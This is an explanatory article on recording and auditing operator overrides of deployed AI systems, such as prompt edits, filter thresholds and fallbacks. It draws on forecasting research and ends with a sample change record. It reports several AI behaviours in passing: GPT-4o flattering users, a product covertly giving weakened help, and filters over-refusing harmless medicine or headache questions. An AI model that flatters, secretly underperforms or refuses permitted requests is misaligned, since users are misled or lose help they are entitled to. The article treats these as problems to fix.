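# Logging and auditing manual overrides of AI systems in deployment

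## What operators change after launch and why it needs a record

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and other AI products keep changing how those products behave after launch, and they can make many of these changes without retraining the model. They reword the model's standing instructions, tighten or loosen the filters around it, lower a default setting, or take a tool away. An *override* is a deliberate change that people make to a deployed system's behaviour without changing the weights of its main model, the numbers that training produced. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system, whether it built the model or uses someone else's.

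A model's answers depend on the system around it as well as its weights. In June 2026, Anthropic launched two products on the same weights. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that sent risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers without those filters. Overrides happen in what *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls the "system layer". The paper puts the weights in a "model layer" and nearly everything else that shapes an answer in the system layer, including prompts, classifiers, tool access, routing rules and the amount of computation a model may use.

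### The parts that people can change

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each user's messages. It sets the assistant's identity, the format of its answers, the tools it has and the cases in which it should refuse. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked and reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors, describes it as the main control that product teams have, and found that operational detail dominates these prompts far more than values or refusals do. An edit takes effect as soon as the new text is deployed. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps load the prompt at the start of every conversation, so an edit to the shared text can reach everyone who opens a new chat there. Anthropic's updates to this prompt do not reach developers who use the model through its API, the interface for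 other companies' software. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a typical edit from January 2026, when the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a more conversational default personality. An operator can undo such an edit by restoring the old text, but only if someone kept a copy.

A *filter*, or classifier, is a set of rules or a separate, usually smaller model that scores requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes filters that run on every user request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Switching a filter on or off therefore changes how every request is checked, even if the filter blocks or redirects very few.

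The filter only outputs a score, so someone has to set a *threshold*, the score above which the filter acts. An email spam filter, for example, might score each message from 0 to 100 and move anything above 80 to the junk folder. A dentist's reminder with a "confirm now" link scores 85 and goes to junk. This is a *false positive*, a harmless item that the filter blocks. A fake parcel notice scores 70 and reaches the inbox. This is a *false negative*, a harmful item that the filter lets through. Lowering the threshold to 65 would send the fake notice to junk, but also a school newsletter that scored 68. Raising it to 90 would let the dentist's reminder through, but also a lottery scam that scored 88. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better scores, which means rewriting or retraining the filter.

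A filter's threshold is one of the easiest things in the system to change because it is a single number. A new value applies to every request the filter scores from then on. Restoring the old value restores the old behaviour, but does not recall anything the filter let through in the meantime.

When a filter flags a request, another rule determines whether the system refuses it or sends it to a less capable model, which is called a *fallback*. On Opus 5.5, dual-use biology requests fall back to Opus 5 and higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, while the system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Users see a notice when the model switches, and if they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers on the API get no fallback until they set one up. Fallbacks usually affect a small share of use, and Anthropic reported them in fewer than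 5% of sessions at Fable 5's launch. But a fallback rule can change an answer completely. Fable 5's flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June 2026 and to Opus 5 by August, so the same question could get a different answer from a different model. The operator can easily switch the rule back to the earlier model as long as it still runs that model.

*Default settings* apply to everyone who does not change them, and few people do. The most consequential is reasoning effort, or thinking time, which is how long a model works on a problem before it answers. More effort generally gives better answers but takes more time and costs more money. Anthropic lowered the default in its coding tool Claude Code in March 2026. Its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that most users stayed on the new setting even after the company had added notices about how to change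 it. Fortune (2026) reported that people who paid for the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app or of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025 and conceded that a single default could not suit them all.

Defaults are easy to restore once someone notices they are wrong. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. The update also shortened the Extended setting by mistake. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February, so users who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it for 25 days.

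*Tool permissions* govern what a model can do beyond writing text, such as searching the web or reading a company's files. They can be very narrow or broad. Anthropic's *Release notes* for May 2026 describe new controls that let administrators of a business account choose which connectors (links to outside services), and which tools on them, each role may use. That same month, OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, from two GPT-5.5 models for all users. Restoring a tool takes no more work than removing it, but what a model did with the tool, such as sending an email or deleting a file, may be impossible to undo.

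Several operators can affect a single answer. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) distinguishes instructions for the base model, constraints from the company that deploys it, and prompts for the particular application, all of which may apply at once. Content filters can also differ between providers. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own API does not have this filtering. A customer who sees a change in behaviour may have to ask three companies about the cause.

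### What counts as an override and what does not

An override is something the operator does. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request to get past the filters, but the rules stay the same for everyone else. A user who picks a longer thinking time from the menu isn't overriding anything either, but an operator who shortens the menu is. Behaviour can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in outside content, or errors in a system's stored memories, can change a deployed model's behaviour after it has passed its safety evaluation, even though its weights stay fixed. Those are faults or attacks, though the operator's response to them may well be an override.

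Retraining falls outside the definition because it changes the main model's weights. Swapping one model for another also falls outside it, even when the product keeps its name.

Changes are harder to classify when the filter is itself a trained model. In August 2026 Anthropic released a retrained biology filter for Fable 5, after several weeks of work that Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes. This counts as an override because the main model stayed the same and users saw fewer blocked requests, just as they would have with a new threshold. But retraining a filter takes more time and resources than changing one number, and it needs more testing because the new filter may score any request differently from its predecessor.

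### Why operators reach for overrides

Speed is the most obvious reason operators use overrides. On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. By Sunday the company could see the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced the sycophancy, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Only the prompt edit was an override. Training a new model, rather than restoring an existing one, would have taken longer still.

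Sometimes a problem's cause is fixed too late to help the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which OpenAI traced to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality. By then, training of GPT-5.5 had already started. OpenAI removed the reward from its training and, for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex, added a prompt instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. This was a sensible way to treat the symptom, but unless someone records why it was added, such an instruction can stay in a prompt for years, through several models that do not need it.

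Operators also change models in response to public pressure. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's launch documents that the model would give deliberately weakened help with some advanced AI development work without telling the user. It put the share of traffic affected at roughly 0.03%. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and a day after the launch the company announced that it would make the restriction visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The critics objected to the secrecy, so the small share of traffic did not address their complaint. However, the strength of a reaction is not always a reliable guide to whether a change is right. Before the GPT-4o update, the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it on that basis despite doubts from some of its own expert testers.

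### Why these changes escape the usual checks

OpenAI described how it reviews new models before launch in its account of the GPT-4o episode. Staff run each model on test sets for mathematics, coding, conversation and general usefulness, and experts spend time talking to it. Safety evaluations can block the launch, and the most capable models also face *red teaming*, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. A small share of users then gets the model in a controlled comparison. OpenAI still missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and one lesson it drew was that no launch is really "small".

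A prompt edit can skip every one of those steps. The tools allow it, and the change looks trivial because it may be only a sentence of ordinary English or a number in a settings file. In February 2025, an xAI employee changed the prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok, without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). Three months later, someone got another edit past the company's review process, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

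Ordinary software has the same weakness, and the damage is easier to measure. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, used to release new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with an automatic return to the old version if something broke. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached most of its servers within seconds. In November 2025 one such change caused major failures across the network for about two hours and ten minutes, and in December another cut off 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025) that configuration needed the same caution as code. By May 2026 it had moved most internal configuration changes to gradual release with monitoring and automatic rollback. Operators of AI systems need these checks even more, because a chatbot with a bad prompt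 keeps producing fluent answers, which makes the failure harder to notice than a crashed website.

Outside reviewers also tend to miss these changes. Abraham and Bucknall note that current governance obligations apply mainly to the model, while many changes happen in the layer around it. They also found that AI companies' public changelogs cover launches and prices much more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves. A published safety evaluation may describe a system that has since changed under the same model name.

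An organisation's internal record of changes is often sparse. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes made up to August 2024 in 243 open-source software projects. Only 21.9% of the changes were mentioned in the commit message, the short note that a programmer attaches to each saved change, and some of those notes amounted to "Tweak prompts". The project histories contained the full text of every version, but usually not the reason for the change. These projects were early in the practice of building on language models, and large AI companies may well do better.

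Later readers need that missing reason. Someone investigating a harmful answer has to know which change came before it, so *Context Scaling* asks that incident records name the policy change, memory entry, tool output or model update that preceded the harm. Someone tidying a prompt has to know which lines are still needed. An operator therefore first has to decide what to record for each override. It is harder to decide what justifies an override when a complaint is loud and the fix takes five minutes. Once the complaints stop, someone still has to find out whether the override helped or whether they would have stopped anyway.

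## What forecasting studies show about manual corrections

Manufacturers and shops have faced a similar decision for decades. Their software predicts how many units of each product customers will buy next week or next month, and an employee, the demand planner, may change the prediction. If the company keeps both the software's number and the planner's, a researcher can later compare them with actual sales to see whether each change improved the forecast. On average these corrections have helped companies little, but some kinds help a great deal and others do real damage.

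### How researchers score a correction

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the absolute percentage error, the gap between the forecast and actual sales divided by actual sales. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives the example of software that forecasts 600 units and a planner who raises the number to 650. Customers then buy 580. The software's error is 20 out of 580, or 3.4%, and the planner's is 70 out of 580, or 12.1%. The planner's change made the forecast worse by 8.6 percentage points. Practitioners call the gain or loss in accuracy from a step its *forecast value added*.

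Here sales were below the software's forecast, so any increase would have made the forecast less accurate. Fildes and Goodwin call this a wrong-sided adjustment. An adjustment in the right direction can also reduce accuracy if it is too large. If the software's forecast is *s* and actual sales are *a*, a planner who adds *d* units to a forecast that was too low improves it only when *d* is less than 2(*a* − *s*), which is twice the increase needed. If customers had bought 610 units, an increase of less than 20 would have improved the forecast, but the planner's increase of 50 would still have made it worse.

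Averaging these errors over many forecasts gives the mean absolute percentage error. A few very large errors can dominate the mean, so researchers often report the median as well.

### Four companies and more than 60,000 forecasts

Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin collected over 60,000 forecasts from a national retailer, a food company, the subsidiary of an American drug company and a maker of own-label cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers approved changes. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gives the detailed statistics, and the same team published the study in a journal as *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009).

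Fildes and Goodwin found that planners adjusted 75% of forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company. The 75% figure fits the three manufacturers better than it fits the data as a whole. The retailer had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts a week, so it adjusted only about 8%. Most of the 66,068 forecasts in the 2006 working paper came from the retailer, and planners adjusted 19% of the total. At the drug company, 17 review meetings a month took about 80 hours of staff time.

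The manual corrections lowered the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. The working paper's results by direction show that this modest improvement is the net of two much larger, opposing effects.

| Company | Direction of change | Number of changes | Software's average error | Planners' average error | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
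| Manufacturers | Down | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer | Up | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer | Down | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

The manufacturers' planners cut a forecast's average error by about 20 points when they lowered it, but added about 10 when they raised it. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if these companies had banned upward changes, the remaining adjustments would have improved accuracy by over 20 points instead of 3.6. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the planners changed, rather than just those they lowered, the gain would have been about 9 points, still far more than the 3.6 they achieved.

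Part of the gap between increases and cuts comes from how error is measured. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount, so bad increases raise the mean error more than bad cuts do. On forecasts that the manufacturers raised, the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad increases must have caused most of the harm. But increases were also in the wrong direction more often than cuts, and that comparison doesn't depend on how the size of an error is measured.

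Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, because planners often raise a forecast for a promotion or a price cut, and their colleagues in sales and marketing are enthusiastic about both. The researchers also considered whether planners were right about the extra sales but expected them a month too early. If so, the next month's changes should mostly have been in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues found that after a change in the wrong direction, 33% of the manufacturers' next adjustments were also in the wrong direction, as were 43.3% of the next increases.

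#### Small changes

Small changes improved forecasts little and sometimes made them worse. The researchers suggest that planners make a large change only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. They may make a small change to hedge on a weak rumour, or just to show that someone has looked at the number. The data fit this explanation, since among the manufacturers' increases, the smaller half were in the right direction 55% of the time and the larger half 74%.

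A later case study by Fildes and Goodwin found much the same, according to *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), a blog post by SAS, which sells forecasting software. Just 51.3% of the adjustments improved accuracy, and fewer than 45% of the smallest ones did. SAS adds that even a correct small change wastes time if nobody orders or ships anything differently because of it.

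Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on small adjustments using held-out data and found that it made forecasts less accurate. Cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments raised the manufacturers' average error from 42.5% to 45.1% on forecasts the planners had increased, and from 29.8% to 36.0% on those they had cut. Many of the small cuts had moved the forecast in the right direction, but not far enough, so cancelling them lost useful corrections. The size of a change gives some indication of how good the planner's information was, but it is a poor substitute for asking about that information directly.

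#### The retailer's planners were answering a different question

The retailer's increases doubled the average error, and 83% of them were too large or went the wrong way. But when the researchers asked what the planners were doing, they found that many of the numbers weren't estimates of expected sales. The planners were working out how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand, so that shelves would not run empty. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because sales would exceed that only in an extreme week. That number is bound to look too high when it is scored as an estimate of likely sales.

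This partly clears the planners, but Fildes and Goodwin still found problems. The company called these numbers "forecasts", so other managers could mistake them for expected sales. Nobody had decided what risk of empty shelves was acceptable, or checked whether the changes led to too much stock or too little. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues describe similar confusion in a more recent study by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, where forecasters overestimated sales because they failed to separate a sales forecast from a plan for meeting demand.

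### Why people correct forecasts that need no correcting

Sales go up and down at random, but people readily find reasons for the changes. Fildes and Goodwin borrow an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. On the day in December 2003 when news came of Saddam Hussein's capture, the price of US government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News gave the capture as the explanation both times. A planner can find a reason for last month's dip in sales in the same way, and a statistical forecast includes no competing explanation.

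Adjusting forecasts also encourages people to believe they control the numbers, which psychologists call the illusion of control. In the meetings the researchers watched, managers studied the latest movement in each sales graph closely and often ignored the earlier data. One company refused to use sales history more than three years old because "the trends were different" then, but there was no sign that it had tested the claim. A consultant told the researchers that managers change more of the forecasts they see early in a meeting and accept the later ones once they are tired. That is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some corrections depend more on when a forecast comes up in the meeting than on the product.

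Showing people their results does not always stop them from making needless changes. The working paper cites a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, whose participants kept making such changes even though a display showed them that this was reducing accuracy and costing them money.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), the largest pooled analysis, examined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework and found a similar pattern. Adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, while cuts usually helped, especially large ones. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed instead to respond to cues that had little or no bearing on future sales. In a 2024 talk on the same data, *Judgmental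 adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin named a large error in the previous forecast as one possible trigger. A single large error may be due to chance, in which case correcting for it makes the next forecast worse.

### Corrections to AI forecasts

The forecasting software at the four companies was poor. It used simple, untuned methods, and at two of the companies, just repeating the last sales figure compared well with the software's forecasts. Planners therefore had reason to distrust it. They should have less to correct with more advanced systems.

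Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts from a large European retailer, one for each product in each store on each day of 2019. Planners changed roughly 5% of them, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Only half of the planners' interventions improved the forecast, and on average their changes did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common and often wrong, while large cuts were rarer and generally better.

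One cause was that planners corrected for weather and discounts that the AI had already accounted for. When they knew something outside the system's data, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that a correction improved the forecast rose above 70%, compared with about 50% overall. This is a strong argument for asking what information a planner had before looking at the correction.

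Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied when people should intervene in AI forecasts. They compared different degrees of human involvement for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold to a large Chinese online retailer, matching products by price, turnover and category. People helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high, which is when the urge to intervene may be strongest.

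Labelling a forecasting system "AI" seems to make people correct it more. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. Managers made larger corrections after errors by a system labelled AI than after equal errors by a traditional one. The researchers think people expect more of AI and so react more strongly to its errors. Managers corrected less as the system improved.

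### Ways to get better corrections

A company can treat its planners' changes as useful but biased evidence, and correct for the bias. Fildes and colleagues did this with a simple formula:

corrected forecast = *a* × software's forecast + *b* × planner's change

They estimated the two weights from about the first 80% of each company's data, separately for increases and cuts, and tested them on the rest. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 700, the weighted forecast is only 640.

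On the retailer's increases, the formula reduced the average error from 47.7% to 27.4%, slightly better than the 30.3% of the untouched software. On the manufacturers' increases, it reduced the error from 42.5% to 32.9%, but the software alone had an error of 32.3%, so by that measure the formula mostly undid the planners' harm. It barely improved the manufacturers' cuts, because those planners already gave their information about the right weight. A cruder rule, halving every change, helped with increases but raised the average error on the manufacturers' cuts from 29.8% to 49.3%. In their 2025 analysis, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets also found a debiasing procedure effective. All such corrections need a long record of similar changes with known results, and planners who learn of the formula may start to exaggerate their changes to get around it.

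*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) proposes a method that uses planners' judgment where it is good and relies on it less elsewhere. In its two case studies, which covered more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, planners were good at judging the direction of a change and the size of a cut, but bad at judging the size of an increase. The method performed about as well as more traditional ones, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%.

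Both of those approaches need data. Paul Goodwin tested much simpler methods, which are more useful to an organisation with few past changes to learn from. His *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) describes an experiment with sales patterns that were regular except for foreseeable special events. In one version, the statistical forecast stood unless the participant explicitly asked to change it. In another, participants had to record a reason for any change. In a third, they gave the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast. The first two led people to make better use of the statistical forecast and improved accuracy, while the third worked less well. One possible reason is that asking for the size of an adjustment implies that one is needed, while the other two requirements make people consider whether to change anything.

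Companies keep poor records of why they change forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters, most of them American, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons. Fildes and Goodwin observed four companies, and none did so effectively. Three had software with a notes field, but planners filled it in only occasionally, and when the researchers asked about past changes, the planners could not explain them from the notes. The survey covered different companies, so this does not show that its respondents were wrong, but it casts doubt on what companies mean when they report keeping such records.

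These findings are more consistent than they may seem, because Goodwin's participants had to give a reason before they could make a change, while the companies' planners had an optional box that no one read. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, argues that having to document and justify a change discourages unnecessary ones by making it harder to override the forecast. If that is right, part of the value of writing down a reason comes immediately, from the changes people decide not to make, and the rest depends on someone reviewing the record later.

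### How far this applies to AI overrides

None of these researchers studied system prompts or filters, so applying their findings to prompts and filters requires inference, though some of it seems safe. People who edit prompts are as likely as planners to see a pattern in noise, and they may have more noise to look at, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a company gets an average of ten complaints a week that its filter blocks harmless requests. If complaints arrive independently, it will get 16 or more by chance alone in about one week out of twenty, or two or three weeks a year. Real complaint counts vary more, because one popular post prompts others. If the company loosens the filter after a bad week, the next week will probably be quieter anyway, and the change will look like a success.

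Optimism probably affects overrides too, in the form of confidence in one's own fix. Someone who adds a line to the prompt has a particular bad answer in mind and can picture the line preventing it, but it is much harder to picture the line's effect on thousands of unrelated conversations. Optimistic planners raise their forecasts, but overrides have no equivalent direction, so the forecasting results do not support tightening filters over loosening them.

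The finding about private information is the most useful one to carry over. An operator may know that a law changes next month, that attackers have found a new trick, or that a tool the prompt mentions no longer exists. A model can't account for such facts if they are in neither its training nor its instructions. OpenAI's prompt line about goblins was based on such knowledge, because staff had traced the habit to a reward in training. An operator who only feels that recent answers have been a bit off has no such information, like the planner who tweaks a number by 2%.

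Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence point out that when a forecast passes through several departments, more than one of them may adjust it for the same reason. This double correction can also happen to an AI product whose instructions and filters come from several companies. If each company responds to the same worry about medical advice, the assistant may refuse to discuss even a headache.

The comparison also fails in other ways, nearly always to the operator's disadvantage. A planner's adjusted forecast can be subtracted from next month's sales to measure the error, but a prompt edit has no such score. An instruction to be brief may please people who want quick facts, annoy those who want an explanation and leave out a warning that someone needed, and no single figure shows whether the edit was right overall. A change to a filter's threshold is the closest equivalent to a forecast adjustment, because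 it has a size and a direction. Even then, someone has to judge which blocked requests were harmless, and the operator may never find out about harmful ones that got through.

A planner's error on one product also doesn't affect the others, and over thousands of products the good and bad changes partly offset each other. A prompt edit reaches every user at once. Each edit is a single decision, so an operator who makes 30 a year gathers evidence slowly, and the edits may have too little in common to compare. The debiasing formula therefore can't be used, and an operator can't apply 40% of a prompt edit as a planner can with a forecast adjustment.

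The last difference matters most for finding out whether a change helped. The software's forecast stays in the database after the planner overrules it, so comparing the two takes no extra work. Once a new prompt is live, nobody sees the answers the old one would have given, unless the operator keeps some users on the old version or runs it in the background. Users also adapt by rephrasing requests that the system refused or by no longer asking, so the new prompt receives different questions than the old one would have.

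All of this makes the case for caution stronger than in forecasting, but it doesn't show that operators should intervene less. Leaving a harmful behaviour alone may hurt people, while leaving a forecast alone risks some unsold stock or an empty shelf. The risk of harm can justify a change on weaker evidence. The retailer's planners similarly had good reason to aim above expected sales, but they were wrong never to make that aim explicit.

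### Questions to ask before intervening

The forecasting evidence suggests five questions for anyone about to change a live system.

1. What does the operator know that the system doesn't already take into account? A new law or a fault that someone has traced is a good answer. A general sense that the answers have got worse is not, and it calls for a closer look before anyone edits anything.

2. How common is the problem, and how common was it before? Ten bad answers in a week mean little without the number of similar requests and the count from ordinary weeks. One answer can be enough if the harm is serious, but then the operator is acting on the severity and should be clear about that.

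3. Has someone already corrected for it? The cause may lie in an older prompt line or another company's filter, and removing that may work better than adding a new instruction on top.

4. What is the change supposed to improve, and which mistake would be worse? Two people can agree to "fix the filter" when one of them wants fewer complaints and the other wants fewer dangerous answers.

5. How would anyone find out that the change had made things worse? A planner gets the answer from next month's sales, but an operator has to arrange the comparison before the old version goes offline.

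## What to write down for each change

A change record is for people who were not involved in the change. Existing standards give operators only a starting point, so operators have to design most of the record themselves. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to keep AI assets under version control and to maintain an audit trail that covers a system's prompts. It recommends, but does not require, logging changes to system prompts and other configuration, and it does not list what each entry should contain. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026 but was not yet complete, according to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its subject as logging events in AI systems, which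 need not include why somebody changed a setting.

### The fields and their uses

The record starts with the change itself, which means the old and new numbers for a threshold, or the exact words added or removed for a prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to hold final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A later test linked the line to a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it after four days. A log entry reading "reduced verbosity" would have accurately summarized the intention, but investigators would have needed the exact words to test the line's effect.

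The operator should store the whole new prompt along with the edit, because an edit can look reasonable on its own and still contradict another line. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 edits that had made a prompt inconsistent. In one, the prompt contained "Chapters should be a meaningful length and not short" and, further down, "Keep it short!"

The *configuration versions* identify the complete combination of model, prompt, filters, thresholds and settings before and after the change. The *author* is the person to ask about the change, and the *approver*'s name shows that somebody else looked at it. The *time live* and the *traffic affected* (which products, which models, what share of users) let an investigator match complaints to changes. Anthropic needed this information in spring 2026, when three separate changes to its coding products reached different users on different dates.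 Together they looked like a single general decline in quality, and at first the company struggled to distinguish user reports of the problem from ordinary variation in feedback.

The *triggering evidence* is what people observed, and the *reason* is why they think this particular change is the right response. They need separate fields because the evidence can be sound when the reason is not. For instance, forty complaints about blocked questions may be genuine, but changing the filter won't help if a line in the prompt is causing the blocks. Listing the *alternatives rejected* saves the next person from proposing them again and shows whether anyone considered removing an old instruction before adding a new one.

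The next fields are the *predicted effect*, with a number, the *predicted side effect*, and the *measure of success*, which specifies the data that will be used to judge the change and the value that counts as good enough. The *review date* is when someone compares the prediction with the result. The *expiry date* is when the change lapses unless someone renews it. An expiry date would have suited OpenAI's instruction about goblins, since the company had already removed the cause from its later training. If a protective filter lapsed unnoticed, users could come to harm, so its expiry date should trigger a warning to a named person and leave the filter running.

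*Rollback instructions* list the steps for restoring the previous version, who may take them, and what they cannot undo. The *outcome* field stays empty until the review.

A deployment tool can fill in the text difference, versions, author and time automatically, so people need to write only the parts that require judgment. For a spelling correction, a one-line reason and the automatic fields are probably enough, provided the approver agrees that the edit cannot change the instruction's meaning.

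### Why the prediction comes first

A prediction is useful only if the operator writes it down before seeing any results. Afterwards, almost any result can look like success. Even if complaints don't fall, the operator can claim they would have been higher without the change. An operator who tracks many measures can also pick whichever one improved. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of a noticeable improvement by luck, the chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if the change did nothing.

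A change may have no effect, and this is easy to miss if nobody recorded a prediction. Tafreshipour and colleagues found seven software projects with enough test cases to compare a prompt edit's documented purpose with its effect. The model's answers changed as intended in four projects, did not change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits fail.

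Writing down the predicted number also shows what information is missing. To predict that blocked harmless questions will fall from 1,500 to 320, someone must first find out that there are 1,500. The deployment tool should lock the prediction at release, so that any later correction appears as a separate entry with its own date.

### A filled-in record

The following record is for a fictional assistant that answers the public's questions about health and medicines. Its filter scores the risk of each question from 0 to 1, and users have complained that the filter blocks ordinary questions about doses.

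| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Medicine-risk filter: threshold from 0.50 to 0.70. No other changes. |
| Configuration version | Before: HI-212. After: HI-213. |
| Author and approver | Author: product manager. Approver: clinical safety lead. (A real record would name both.) |
| Time live | Monday 9 March 2026, 10:00 UTC. |
| Traffic affected | Web and mobile apps, about 100,000 questions a week. A random 10% of users stay on HI-212. |
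| Triggering evidence | 46 complaints about blocked medicine questions in four weeks, up from 15 to 22 in earlier four-week periods. Two pharmacists then reviewed 300 random blocked questions. Of the 180 that scored 0.50 to 0.70, 177 were harmless. Of the 120 that scored higher, 48 were. |
| Reason | The filter reacts to almost any mention of a dose. Between 0.50 and 0.70 it mostly keeps safety information from people who need it. |
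| Alternatives rejected | Threshold of 0.60: unblocks only about half as many questions. Exempting common painkillers: people can overdose on those too. Retraining the filter: a better fix, but not ready until June. |
| Predicted effect | Harmless questions blocked fall from 1,500 to 320 per 100,000 questions. |
| Predicted side effect | About 20 more harmful questions per 100,000 reach the main model (plausible range 4 to 57). Its prompt still tells it to refuse them. |
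| Measure of success | Fewer than 500 harmless questions blocked, and fewer than 40 extra harmful ones let through, per 100,000. Pharmacists judge random samples of both. |
| Review date | 8 April 2026. |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2026. The threshold returns to 0.50 unless the clinical safety lead renews the change. |
| Rollback instructions | The on-call engineer restores HI-212 without further approval, and does so at once if any answer gives a dangerous dose. This cannot recall answers already given, so pull the list of affected conversations from the answer log. |
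| Outcome (added 8 April) | Harmless questions blocked: about 410 per 100,000, against 1,580 for users still on HI-212. Extra harmful questions let through: about 30. No dangerous doses found in the sample. Change kept until expiry. |

The change met both of its targets, but both predictions were too optimistic. Someone writing the record in April could truthfully have reported that harmless blocks fell by about three quarters, "as expected", without revealing that the first review had underestimated the number of harmful questions. Complaints prompted the change, but a fall in complaints does not count towards its success, because they would probably have fallen anyway.

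### Tying each answer to a configuration

An investigator can't make much use of the change record without knowing which configuration produced a given answer. The time of the answer isn't enough to identify it, because during a gradual release different users can have different configurations at the same time. In the example, two people who asked the same question at noon on 9 March could have had different thresholds. Each entry in the answer log should therefore include the configuration version, the filter's score, what the filter did, and, if there was a fallback, which model replied.

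One way to make the version reliable is to compute it from the configuration. The deployment tool writes every part of the configuration into one file in a fixed order: model version, full prompt, filter version, thresholds, tools and default settings. It then runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same configuration always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a different one. "HI-213" can then be a readable label for that string.

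The file should also include experiments. When Anthropic investigated a fault that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026, two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce, one of which was running only inside the company.

Computed versions also reveal changes that nobody recorded. If the answer log contains a version with no matching change record, someone altered the system outside the process. Comparing the answer log with the change records every day could have flagged edits like those to Grok's prompt in 2025 without relying on users to notice strange answers. This method is less useful to operators who build on another company's model, because they can record only the version name that the supplier gives them. ETSI recommends that developers help these customers evaluate model changes, for example through early access and versioned APIs.

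### Making later edits detectable

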